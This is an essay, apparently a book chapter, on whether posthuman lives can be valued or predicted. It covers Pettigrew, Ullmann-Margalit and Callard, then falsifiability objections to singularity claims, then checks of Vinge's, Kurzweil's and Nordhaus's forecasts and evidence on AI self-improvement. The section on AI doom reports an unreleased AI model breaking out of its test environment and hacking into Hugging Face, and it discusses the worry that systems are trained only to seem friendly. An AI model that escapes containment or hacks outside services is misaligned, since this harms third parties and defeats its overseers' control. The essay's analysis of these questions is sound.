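If Nora at twenty has a weight of 0.1, Nora now has 0.4 and her later self has 0.5, the human life scores 5.96 and the posthuman life 5.24. If the weights of Nora at twenty and Nora now are swapped, the posthuman life wins by the same margin. Her later selves make no difference in this example, because each life would suit the woman living it equally well, so the answer depends on whether her ambitions at twenty count for more than what she cares about now.

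Many people would think it strange to have such an operation for the sake of an ambition they had lost. Pettigrew himself raises this problem with the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician but now cares only about physics, and must decide whether to join a band. Giving past selves no weight would avoid this result, but then Nora could ignore a commitment as soon as she stopped caring about it. The averages also assume that a 6.2 from a human and a 6.2 from a posthuman mean the same thing. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare the values of different selves on one scale, and the comparison would be much harder if one self had a very different kind of mind.

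If Nora may reasonably choose among several sets of weights for her selves, she still cannot rank the two lives, because neither is better under every set. She can use Pettigrew's method to see what her choice depends on, but the method does not determine which life she should choose.

### Big decisions and gradual ones

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices like Nora's before Paul or Pettigrew did. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory likewise works for middle-sized decisions, such as which car to buy. A big decision is irrevocable and transforms the person who makes it. That person knows this when deciding, and the rejected life continues to cast a shadow over the chosen one.

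Ullmann-Margalit calls this opting, and distinguishes it from converting and drifting. A convert feels no doubt about which path is right, as when Nora accepts the operation because she has become certain it is her destiny. A drifter changes her life through small steps without facing the whole choice, as when Nora accepts a series of small enhancements without noticing where they lead.

Ullmann-Margalit found opting problematic because a rational choice has to fit the chooser's beliefs and desires, and here there are two sets of them. Nora as she is now may judge the operation by her love for her husband, while the posthuman Nora would judge it by desires that the operation gave her. Ullmann-Margalit saw no neutral position from which to decide between them. She thought such choices might therefore resemble picking one of several identical tins of soup, where a person has a reason to take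 a tin but none to take one rather than another. The comparison is only partly right, because Nora has strong reasons on both sides and, unlike someone picking a tin, would probably be troubled by losing the life she didn't choose.

Agnes Callard objects to treating such changes as the result of a single decision. She argues that people usually become parents, musicians or doctors by gradually learning to value what those lives involve. Thomason explains in *Aspiration* that, on Callard's view, people who decide to have children have often spent years imagining parenthood and watching other people's children, so the decision is only one part of a longer process.

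Callard calls this process aspiration. In one of her examples, a student who does not yet enjoy classical music takes a class to learn to love it. She can't yet give the reasons a music lover would give, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. But she knows that her present reasons are inadequate and expects to find better ones. Callard calls reasons held in this way proleptic, and *Aspiration* argues that they can make it rational to pursue a value that one does not yet fully grasp.

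A critical review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that the aspirants in Callard's account respect music without wanting to listen to it. On this criticism, a proleptic reason combines a reason the student has, such as chocolate, with one she doesn't have, such as the beauty of the music. It would be simpler to say that she already enjoys music a little and wants to enjoy it more. Many real students are probably like this. For Nora, the simpler account works if posthuman understanding extends something she already enjoys, but not if it is entirely new to her.

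Callard's account fits an overnight operation badly. Nora could prepare for years by studying mathematics and talking to people with smaller enhancements, and this might improve her reasons for wanting a larger mind. But if the surgeon then rewired her brain to make her love posthuman mathematics, the operation would replace the last and largest part of her aspiration, which is learning to value that mathematics through her own efforts.

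Changing the offer shows where the philosophers disagree. Suppose a thousand teachers like Nora had already had the operation, and reliable tests showed that 900 of them valued their new lives at 9. Pettigrew would treat this as strong evidence for accepting, although Nora's present values would still count. Paul would say Nora still did not know what the new life was like. Ullmann-Margalit could point out that all 900 were judging by their new desires.

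Suppose instead that nobody has had the operation, but the surgeon could carry it out in fifty stages over ten years, and Nora could stop at any point. Pettigrew would have little to calculate with at first, though Nora would gain evidence at each stage. Callard could regard the ten years as an aspiration if Nora used each stage to learn what the next might be good for. Ullmann-Margalit would worry that Nora might drift. Paul could allow that each stage made the next easier to imagine, but if the fiftieth were as new to Nora as colour was to Mary, she could not learn its value from the first forty-nine.

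### What a person may choose

If the two lives cannot be ranked, whether Nora can justify choosing either depends on the theory of choice. On one theory, a person may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Nora would then be unjustified whatever she did, since refusing the operation is also a choice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker requirement, that the chosen option must not be worse than any other. By this standard, Nora may accept or refuse the operation.

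Chang disagrees with Sen about truly incomparable options, because she thinks a justified choice must rest on some positive comparison between them. But being on a par is such a comparison, so if Nora's two lives are on a par, she may choose either one. Chang adds that when a person's existing reasons do not settle the matter, she can create a new reason by committing herself to one option. If Nora committed herself to her marriage, she would have a further reason to stay human, although it would not have been a mistake to commit herself to understanding instead.

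Freedom of this kind can leave Nora worse off. Suppose the operation were reversible and she began with the improved human life of (8.5, 2). She could exchange it for the posthuman life of (2, 8), because neither is better, and later exchange that for her original human life of (8, 2) for the same reason. Both exchanges are permissible, but she ends up with a life that is worse under every weight than the one she started with. Broome answers that she may change her mind only if she is willing to disown her earlier choice, rather than stand by both. An irreversible operation would at least prevent this sequence of exchanges.

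Nora may make this choice for herself, but it doesn't follow that someone else may make it for her. If her husband had the surgeon operate while she slept, he could not justify it by saying that posthuman life is better, because it isn't. Her gratitude afterwards would not be enough to justify it either. Pettigrew discusses a related worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Someone nudged into a transformative experience may approve of the nudge only because the experience changed her values.

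Nora may accept the operation because she wants to understand more of the world, which is a good reason. Her sister, with the same offer and prospects, may refuse because she wants to remain close to her family. Neither has to show that the other is wrong.

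## The objection that the claim is unfalsifiable

To compare Nora's two lives, we had to assume that someone could describe a posthuman life well enough to score it. A defender of the strong unknowability claim would say that nobody can. Critics have long objected that no evidence could count against such a position, but they have meant different things by this, and some versions of the objection are much better than others.

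### Predictions without a date

A prediction that a singularity will happen one day, with no date given, would be confirmed if one happened, but no number of years without one could refute it, because it might still happen later. Popper accepted that his criterion has this result, and he classed every bare claim that something exists at some place and time as unfalsifiable. A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming a date, as Vinge came close to doing when he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030.

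A date for the singularity is little help if nobody can tell whether it has happened. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was on "the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in June that humanity was already past it. In the summer of 2026 both men were saying that the singularity had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, neither had defined it. He then tested the claim against several definitions. If the singularity means that technology has grown beyond human control, he argued, the claim is false, because people can still switch the machines off. If it means that people have merged with AI and become much smarter, that hasn't happened either. Evidence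 can therefore count against the claim once somebody defines the singularity.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports Bostrom's suggestion that people might not notice when they pass the singularity. Someone falling into a black hole likewise crosses the event horizon without noticing any change. If he is right, life seeming normal is no evidence that the singularity hasn't happened. But an astronaut who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was, and nobody has a comparable formula for technology.

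A forecaster can also change the quantity she tracks. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Alexander Chislenko recalled that enthusiasts had plotted the growth of population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the explosion of that one quantity. He once worked out with his son when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

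The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a less strict standard in 1970. Scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. Lakatos therefore judged a whole research programme over many years. He called it progressive if its supporters' changes led to new predictions, some of which succeeded, and degenerating if the changes only explained away failures.

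By Lakatos's standard, followers of Vinge who reach 2031 without a singularity may move the date, but they should also predict something new and be right about it. The standard is less strict than it sounds, because Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover. Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard never obliges anyone to abandon a programme.

### Claims that end inquiry

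Anders Sandberg worried about the effect of such claims on research. He thought the most dangerous meaning of "singularity" was a change into something completely different and unknowable. Discussions tended to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and begged Vinge to rebuke the fans who told other people off for trying to analyse the subject.

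An example in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adapted from David Deutsch, shows what is wrong with answers of this kind. If someone says that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it, a year without a winter would be no evidence against the claim. Likewise, "posthumans act for reasons beyond our understanding" fits whatever posthumans do. The myth of Persephone, in which winter comes when the goddess Demeter grieves for her absent daughter, is better in one respect because it can be tested. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has summer during the northern winter. But a storyteller could replace Demeter's grief with some other god's anger and get the same winter. Deutsch asks for explanations whose details are hard to vary while still accounting for what they explain.

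One of Vinge's reasons for thinking posthumans unknowable was that they would exchange thoughts at enormous speed. He could have drawn the same conclusion from extra senses or lives of ten thousand years, so his explanation is also rather easy to vary.

But a claim about the limits of knowledge need not end inquiry. Meteorologists think chaos makes detailed weather forecasts fail beyond about two weeks. They can explain this limit, measure how quickly forecasts get worse, and still predict that July will be warmer than January in London. Sandberg's complaint is fair against someone who says nothing can be known and gives no reason others can check.

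### True by definition

In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew told a story about two explorers who find flowers and weeds in a jungle clearing. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find nobody. The first explorer then says the gardener is invisible, has no scent and cannot be touched. The other asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

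Defenders of the incomprehension claim could retreat in the same way. Suppose a machine that outperforms every scientist explains its work, and people understand the explanation. A defender could reply that the machine isn't truly posthuman, and say the same of every later machine that people understand. "Posthuman" would then mean something like "too advanced for humans to understand". Nothing could contradict the claim that humans cannot understand posthumans, because it would be true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried.

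To avoid making the claim true by definition, we should define posthumans by what they can do before we ask whether anyone understands them. Bostrom's definition does this, because a woman who is healthy at 300 meets it whether or not her neighbours understand her. Defenders may prefer a stricter definition that counts only beings we can't understand as posthuman, but then they have to show that such beings will ever exist.

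### Faith and degrees of belief

In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people who expect a singularity are fideists, who rely on faith where they should have arguments. They compared the singularity with Christian miracles, because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. They thought believers in the singularity had neither deduced it from certain premises nor shown from observation that it is probable. They added that Christian thinkers such as Leibniz and William Paley regarded belief without argument as little more than wishful thinking.

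The three did not conclude that the singularity won't happen. They used "singularity" to mean only the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, so their charge doesn't apply to claims about the value of posthuman life.

Vinge replied that purely deductive argument is of little use outside mathematics, and that people can rarely run decisive experiments on the future of technology. Planners therefore consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of those involved had a little faith, since without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but also innovate less.

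His reply is convincing as far as certainty goes. An engineer can expect a new bridge to stand without being certain or relying on faith. There is also much more evidence about machine intelligence than there was in 2012, including the mathematics that OpenAI published in 2026.

The engineer has a degree of belief, which evidence can raise or lower without settling the matter. Suppose a reader gives the incomprehension claim a probability of 50%. She then learns that Go players improved after studying superhuman programs. She thinks this result was 90% likely if humans can understand more capable minds and 60% likely if they can't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the incomprehension claim is now

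(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4.

The evidence lowered her confidence from 50% to 40%. Her confidence would not have changed if she had thought the result equally likely whether the claim was true or false. A claim is completely immune to evidence, in this broader sense, only if every possible observation is as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Few claims about posthumans meet that condition.

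But the reader had to supply the 90% and the 60% herself. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, but nobody has records of humans trying to understand posthumans. Another reader could therefore choose different numbers and become more confident in the claim than before. If both readers state their numbers, they can at least see where they disagree.

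*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that discussing the singularity is justified even for someone who thinks it very unlikely, because its impact would be so great. This is a good reason to study the possibility, but not a reason to believe it will happen.

### A trilemma about the word "singularity"

The philosopher Melvin Chen argued in 2023 that people who expect a technological singularity face three unattractive options. They can use the word "singularity" literally, as a metaphor, or without any meaning.

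In the literal sense, a singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Chen thinks such points turn up in equations but probably never in nature. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to human population growth, and the equation reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. It gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number. So the literal claim can be tested, and this version of it failed. Vinge had already said that he never meant anything to become infinite.

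If "singularity" is a metaphor for radical change brought about by accelerating technology, Chen objects that the data are compatible with a rival view. Progress may follow an S-curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off at a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−kt)).

Early on, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(kt). It always falls short of the exponential by the fraction y/L. When progress has reached 1% of the ceiling, the curves differ by only 1%, which nobody could detect in rough historical data.

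This is a good reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't make the claim unfalsifiable, because later data could distinguish the two curves. Vinge's idea also doesn't require growth without limit. If the ceiling is far above human intelligence, progress could level off and still produce the minds he described.

Chen argues that if the word "singularity" has no sense, then claims that contain it are unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific, and people should stop using the word. But Popper's criterion doesn't apply to meaningless sentences, because they make no claim, and we have to understand a claim before we can ask what would contradict it. Chen also grants that machines with superhuman intelligence may arrive even if talk of a singularity is nonsense. We could then ask the same questions by replacing "after the singularity" with "once superintelligent machines exist".

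### Whether the claim defeats itself

Other critics think they can reject the claim without evidence because it refutes itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this kind of charge against Kuhn and Feyerabend in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He thought it incoherent to say that nobody can translate Galileo's concepts into ours and then describe those concepts at length. Someone who says that posthuman lives are incomparable with human ones seems to have a similar problem, since she is already claiming to know something about posthuman lives.

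We can know that something is unknowable, though. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died. We can be confident of this without knowing the number, because nobody counted them and the body is gone. In the same way, someone who doesn't know what posthumans will value could still have good reason to think that humans can't find out.

The charge is much stronger against someone who claims both that nobody knows anything about posthuman lives and that no posthuman life is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a human one. Both claims could be true. But anyone who knew the second would know something about posthuman lives, which would make the first false. So a person who accepts the first cannot claim to know the second. Similarly, "It is raining in Lima, but nobody knows whether it is" could be true, but nobody could be in a position to say it.

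To show that neither life is better, we need some details, such as Nora's scores for closeness and understanding. A defender of the no-ranking claim must therefore give up the strong unknowability claim, which removes the contradiction.

Vinge's remark about good and evil is easier to defend against this charge. He described posthumans with ordinary concepts such as copying and merging, but he never said those concepts would stop applying.

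### The objection to predictions of AI doom

In recent years critics have directed the objection mainly at a different claim, that superintelligent machines will probably kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. He adds that the claim about superintelligent machines contradicts itself, because the machines would have to be capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could derail them. The claim is consistent, because a machine could be extremely good at pursuing a goal that its makers had given it by mistake, such as Bostrom's park benches.

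Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a more careful case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that machines trained by present methods will have preferences very unlike human ones, and that once these machines are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that if this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

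Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because companies train the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be used to distrust a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone.

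S.K. gave a point-by-point answer in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. argues that AI systems already show alien drives, such as the obsession with spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o. S.K. also points out that no known system could survive without humans or take over, so it means little that none has tried. The second point is fair, but together the two points invite the charge of unfalsifiability again, because S.K. counts strange behaviour in favour of the theory and discounts normal behaviour. S.K. would need to say in advance what behaviour in present systems would count against the theory.

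A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave Barnett and colleagues a different reply, saying that a logical argument about what very capable systems would do can be sound before any such system exists. That is true, but the argument's premises still need support. Some of them are about how training works, which researchers can study now.

In an earlier exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. For example, some people might predict that a fire in a room will grow and kill the dog inside, and others that it will grow but somehow leave the dog alive. Both sides expect the same things until the last moment, so neither can accuse the other of failing to make testable predictions. Another participant replied that a theory that allows the sky to be either green or not green is unfalsifiable whatever its rivals say. Both are right,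 because people may be unable to test a theory either when its rival makes the same predictions or when the theory itself makes none.

Some evidence came in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, experts thought the model was only trying to carry out its instructions as efficiently as possible, and the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed the people who had failed to isolate it properly. The incident counts against the expectation that such systems would stay where their makers put them, but it is much weaker evidence of whether their preferences are alien.

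This dispute is about what machines will want and do, whereas the claim about values is about whether people can judge the result. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly think people can, since they call on everyone to prevent it. So even if the objection succeeded against their book, it might still fail against Vinge.

### Which of the five claims the objection fits

The objection fits some of the five claims about posthumans much better than others.

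| Claim | What would count against it | Does the objection succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowability, strong form | Any well-supported fact about posthumans | No. Known physical limits already contradict it |
| Unknowability, mild form | Evidence that people foresee posthumans as well as they foresaw past advances | Yes, until someone says which past forecasts to compare |
| Incomprehension | A posthuman whom unaltered humans understand | Only if defenders then deny that it was posthuman |
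| Lapse of moral concepts | A posthuman who makes and keeps a promise | Partly, because the claim mixes facts with questions about concepts |
| No ranking | A posthuman life that is plainly better or worse than a human one | No, but argument can refute it without any observation |
| No prior test | A good test of any other claim before a transition | No |

The claim that moral concepts will lapse is partly factual and partly conceptual. The factual part is that posthumans will often merge their minds, which observers could check if posthumans existed. The conceptual part is that nobody can be bound by a promise unless one mind lasts from the promise to its fulfilment. No observation of posthumans would settle that, so we assessed it by imagining Ann's two copies and asking whether her brother could still hold them to her promise.

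The no-ranking claim is also mainly philosophical. The case of a posthuman life of unbroken agony refutes its most sweeping version, even though nobody has lived such a life. A defender can still claim that some pairs of lives are impossible to rank, and philosophers will keep using cases like Nora's to argue about that.

Popper would not have objected to such arguments. He thought that no observation could refute philosophical theories such as determinism, but that people could still criticise them rationally by asking what problem a theory addresses and whether it solves it better than its rivals. Anyone who rejects every thesis about value because it is unfalsifiable must also reject the thesis that cruelty is wrong.

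The opposite view, Kurzweil's prediction that posthumans will have more love and beauty in their lives, is no easier to test today. Critics who dismiss Vinge's view only because nobody can observe posthumans should therefore dismiss Kurzweil's too. Kurzweil's supporters might say that we should expect values to last unless we have evidence that they won't, since people still value love after thousands of years of change. This is reasonable, but all those changes happened to beings with human minds.

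Critics who say that nobody can test any of these views before posthumans exist are accepting the last claim in the table. That claim is already false if arguments and known physics count as tests, because they have ruled out the most extreme versions of the unknowability and no-ranking claims. It could still be true of the incomprehension claim, if people cannot learn from present machines whether they could understand a much greater mind.

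## What can be checked before a transition

We can check a forecast of when posthumans will arrive before any exist. Vinge and Kurzweil both gave dates and described developments that people would see first, so we can compare many of their predictions with the state of the world in November 2026.

### Vinge's dates and symptoms

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030.

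The window came from trends in hardware, but experts disagreed widely about how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The fastest computer on the first official ranking, in June 1993, performed about 60 billion calculations a second. By 2025 the fastest performed more than 1.7 billion billion, about 30 million times as many. Hardware overtook the brain long ago if the optimists were right, but still falls short by a factor of about 350 if the pessimists were.

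Vinge also said that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvements required. A plateau would therefore have counted against his prediction. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity for AI computing now doubles every seven months.

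The symptoms he expected if a singularity was coming are harder to judge. He predicted that automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. The first part has come true in programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand in its early days, and its coding agents can now write entire files. The company put the share of its finished code written by Claude, its AI model, at 80% in May 2026. There is little sign of technological unemployment. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

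Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster and radical ones to become commonplace quickly. Many people would say this has happened, but he proposed no way to measure it. Even clear symptoms would be only moderate evidence for a singularity, because we would also see them if AI became very useful but stopped improving just short of human ability.

He thought that enhancing people with computers was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, and he was probably wrong. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. When organisers tried this, such teams outplayed computers alone for some years, but chess programs later became so strong that a human partner had little to add. He also thought that a link into the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. In 2023 researchers reported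 that an implant let a woman paralysed by a stroke communicate at 78 words a minute. This helps her greatly, but it is slower than ordinary speech, and machines have improved much faster than such links.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who questioned it in writing could not reliably tell it from a person. He predicted the singularity for 2045. Neither date has arrived, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019 that people can already check.

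Kurzweil was the first to score his predictions for 2009. He counted 102 of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. The 127 include twelve that he called "essentially correct" because they came true within a year or two of the predicted date.

To get an outside opinion on Ray Kurzweil's predictions, Stuart Armstrong picked ten at random and judged five to be more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, did the same. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports both groups' ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

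| Assessors | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (second count) | 2009 | 86% | – | 14% not counted as correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil and the volunteers graded his predictions differently partly because of how people count them. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for a statement that few people in 1999 would have doubted. Many of his predictions also depend on the same technology, so if virtual reality disappoints, a dozen statements about it fail at once. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes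 his predictions for being vague.

Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about three-dimensional phone calls and artificial touch, were judged false by every volunteer who rated them. The volunteers rated his prediction that society would still have an underclass as the most accurate. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance, were false in 2019 but arguably came true a year later. Kurzweil could claim both, but a pandemic caused the change, not a technological advance he had foreseen.

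Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, given how specific the predictions were. That is plausible, but nobody knows what percentage chance would produce, and no one asked ordinary people in 1999 to make predictions for comparison. It is clearer that Kurzweil did worse over twenty years than over ten. Since he named 2045 forty years in advance, his record gives little reason to trust that date to within a decade. The 2029 date has held up better than his forecasts about virtual reality, because machines can already hold conversations that many people mistake for human ones.

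In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours each. Kurzweil wins if at least two judges take the machine for a human and the judges, on the whole, rank it as at least as human as two of the three humans. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and to a human for five minutes picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Their result favours Kurzweil but can't settle the bet, because a judge can find out much more in two hours than in five minutes.

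### Whether forecasters pick dates they will live to see

Some sceptics attribute such dates to wishful thinking. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible at about the time they would turn seventy. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people who welcome a future technology tend to predict that it will arrive just before they die.

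Armstrong and Sotala tested this on a larger sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, comparing each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster near the ends of the forecasters' lives. Forecasters of all ages most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to attract interest but too distant for anyone to check the prediction soon.

Vinge does not fit the law well. He would have been 85 at the end of his predicted window, and he died in 2024 at 79. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, which is beyond a normal life expectancy, but he expects medicine to keep him alive indefinitely. Any date he predicted would therefore fall within his expected lifetime, so his case can't test the law.

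Even if the law were true, it would show only that some forecasters had a motive for bias. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives better grounds for caution. It examines five cases, including Kurzweil's, and finds that experts on the subject are generally overconfident.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics rather than in forecasters' records. He defined a singularity as a point after which computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply, and argued that reaching it depends on how easily information can replace other things.

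Suppose a household spends half its money on information and half on food and haircuts, and the price of information halves every year. If the household keeps buying the same quantities, information falls to a third of its spending after one year and a fifth after two. Further progress in computing then matters less and less to it. If the household instead switches to information so heavily that its spending on information rises, the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes the largest part and overall growth speeds up. The same reasoning applies to firms that can replace workers with computers.

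His main tests, which used mostly American data, were as follows.

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity would do | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shift it towards products whose prices are falling fastest | Not happening |
| Productivity | Make it grow faster and faster | Not happening |
| Capital compared with output | Make capital grow ever faster than output | Not happening |
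| Wages | Make them grow faster and faster | Not happening |
| Capital's share of national income | Raise it towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Share of computers and software in all capital | Raise it towards 100% | Rising slowly |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two trends that pointed towards one were so slow that he expected no sharp acceleration for many decades.

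He finished this work before firms were using chatbots and coding agents, and later figures only partly support him. American labour productivity grew by somewhat more than 2% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but slower than during the internet boom around 2000, so there is no sign of runaway growth. The share of income going to capital has kept rising. Workers in American businesses outside farming received about 63% of the value of output in 2000 and about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. If their share kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 150 years.

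Spending on AI hardware has changed much more, and computing capacity now doubles in months. But spending and capacity are still inputs. The executives who had so far seen no effect of AI on their firms expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

These tests could also miss a singularity that begins inside a few companies. If machines got much better at designing machines but at little else, national statistics would barely change until the results reached other firms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this quite possible. They think the narrow abilities useful for improving AI are more likely to accelerate first than the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy.

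### Thorstad's argument

David Thorstad's objection concerns that earlier stage. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he asks why we should expect machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

The first is that good ideas become harder to find. Firms now need about eighteen times as many researchers to double the number of components on a chip as they did in the early 1970s. The second is that progress may depend on whichever step is hardest to improve, such as the slow experiments that Max More pointed to. The third is that large gains in computing power have often produced modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have tended to gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubled.

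Defenders of the intelligence explosion often assume that a more intelligent machine will be better at designing machines in proportion to its intelligence. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, then after fifty generations the machines are about 117 times as good as the first. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they never become more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument is compatible with both sequences. Thorstad objects that writers have assumed something like the first sequence without showing why the second is wrong.

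### The newest evidence on self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion is now usually called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers use the term for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for machines that need no human help. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense has already begun.

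Cunningham and colleagues ask a more exact question. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, would each improvement in AI speed up the next ones enough for progress to go on accelerating? In their model this happens if

r × e × c > 1,

where the three numbers measure the links in a loop:

- r is the return to research. It measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
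- c measures how much a model's capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, c is about 6.5. Tripling efficiency therefore adds about 7 points.
- e measures how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort.

The loop sustains itself if e, the productivity gain per point, is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

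Their estimate puts the strength of the whole loop at about 0.56. A loop weaker than 1 still speeds up progress. If its strength stays at k, feedback in the model eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, about 2.3 when k is 0.56 and 10 when k is 0.9. There is no such limit when k is above 1.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

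The model predicts a doubling for a loop with a strength of 0.5, so METR's result does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a different model, in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising, to four and then ten times its old level, without a matching increase in staff or computing power.

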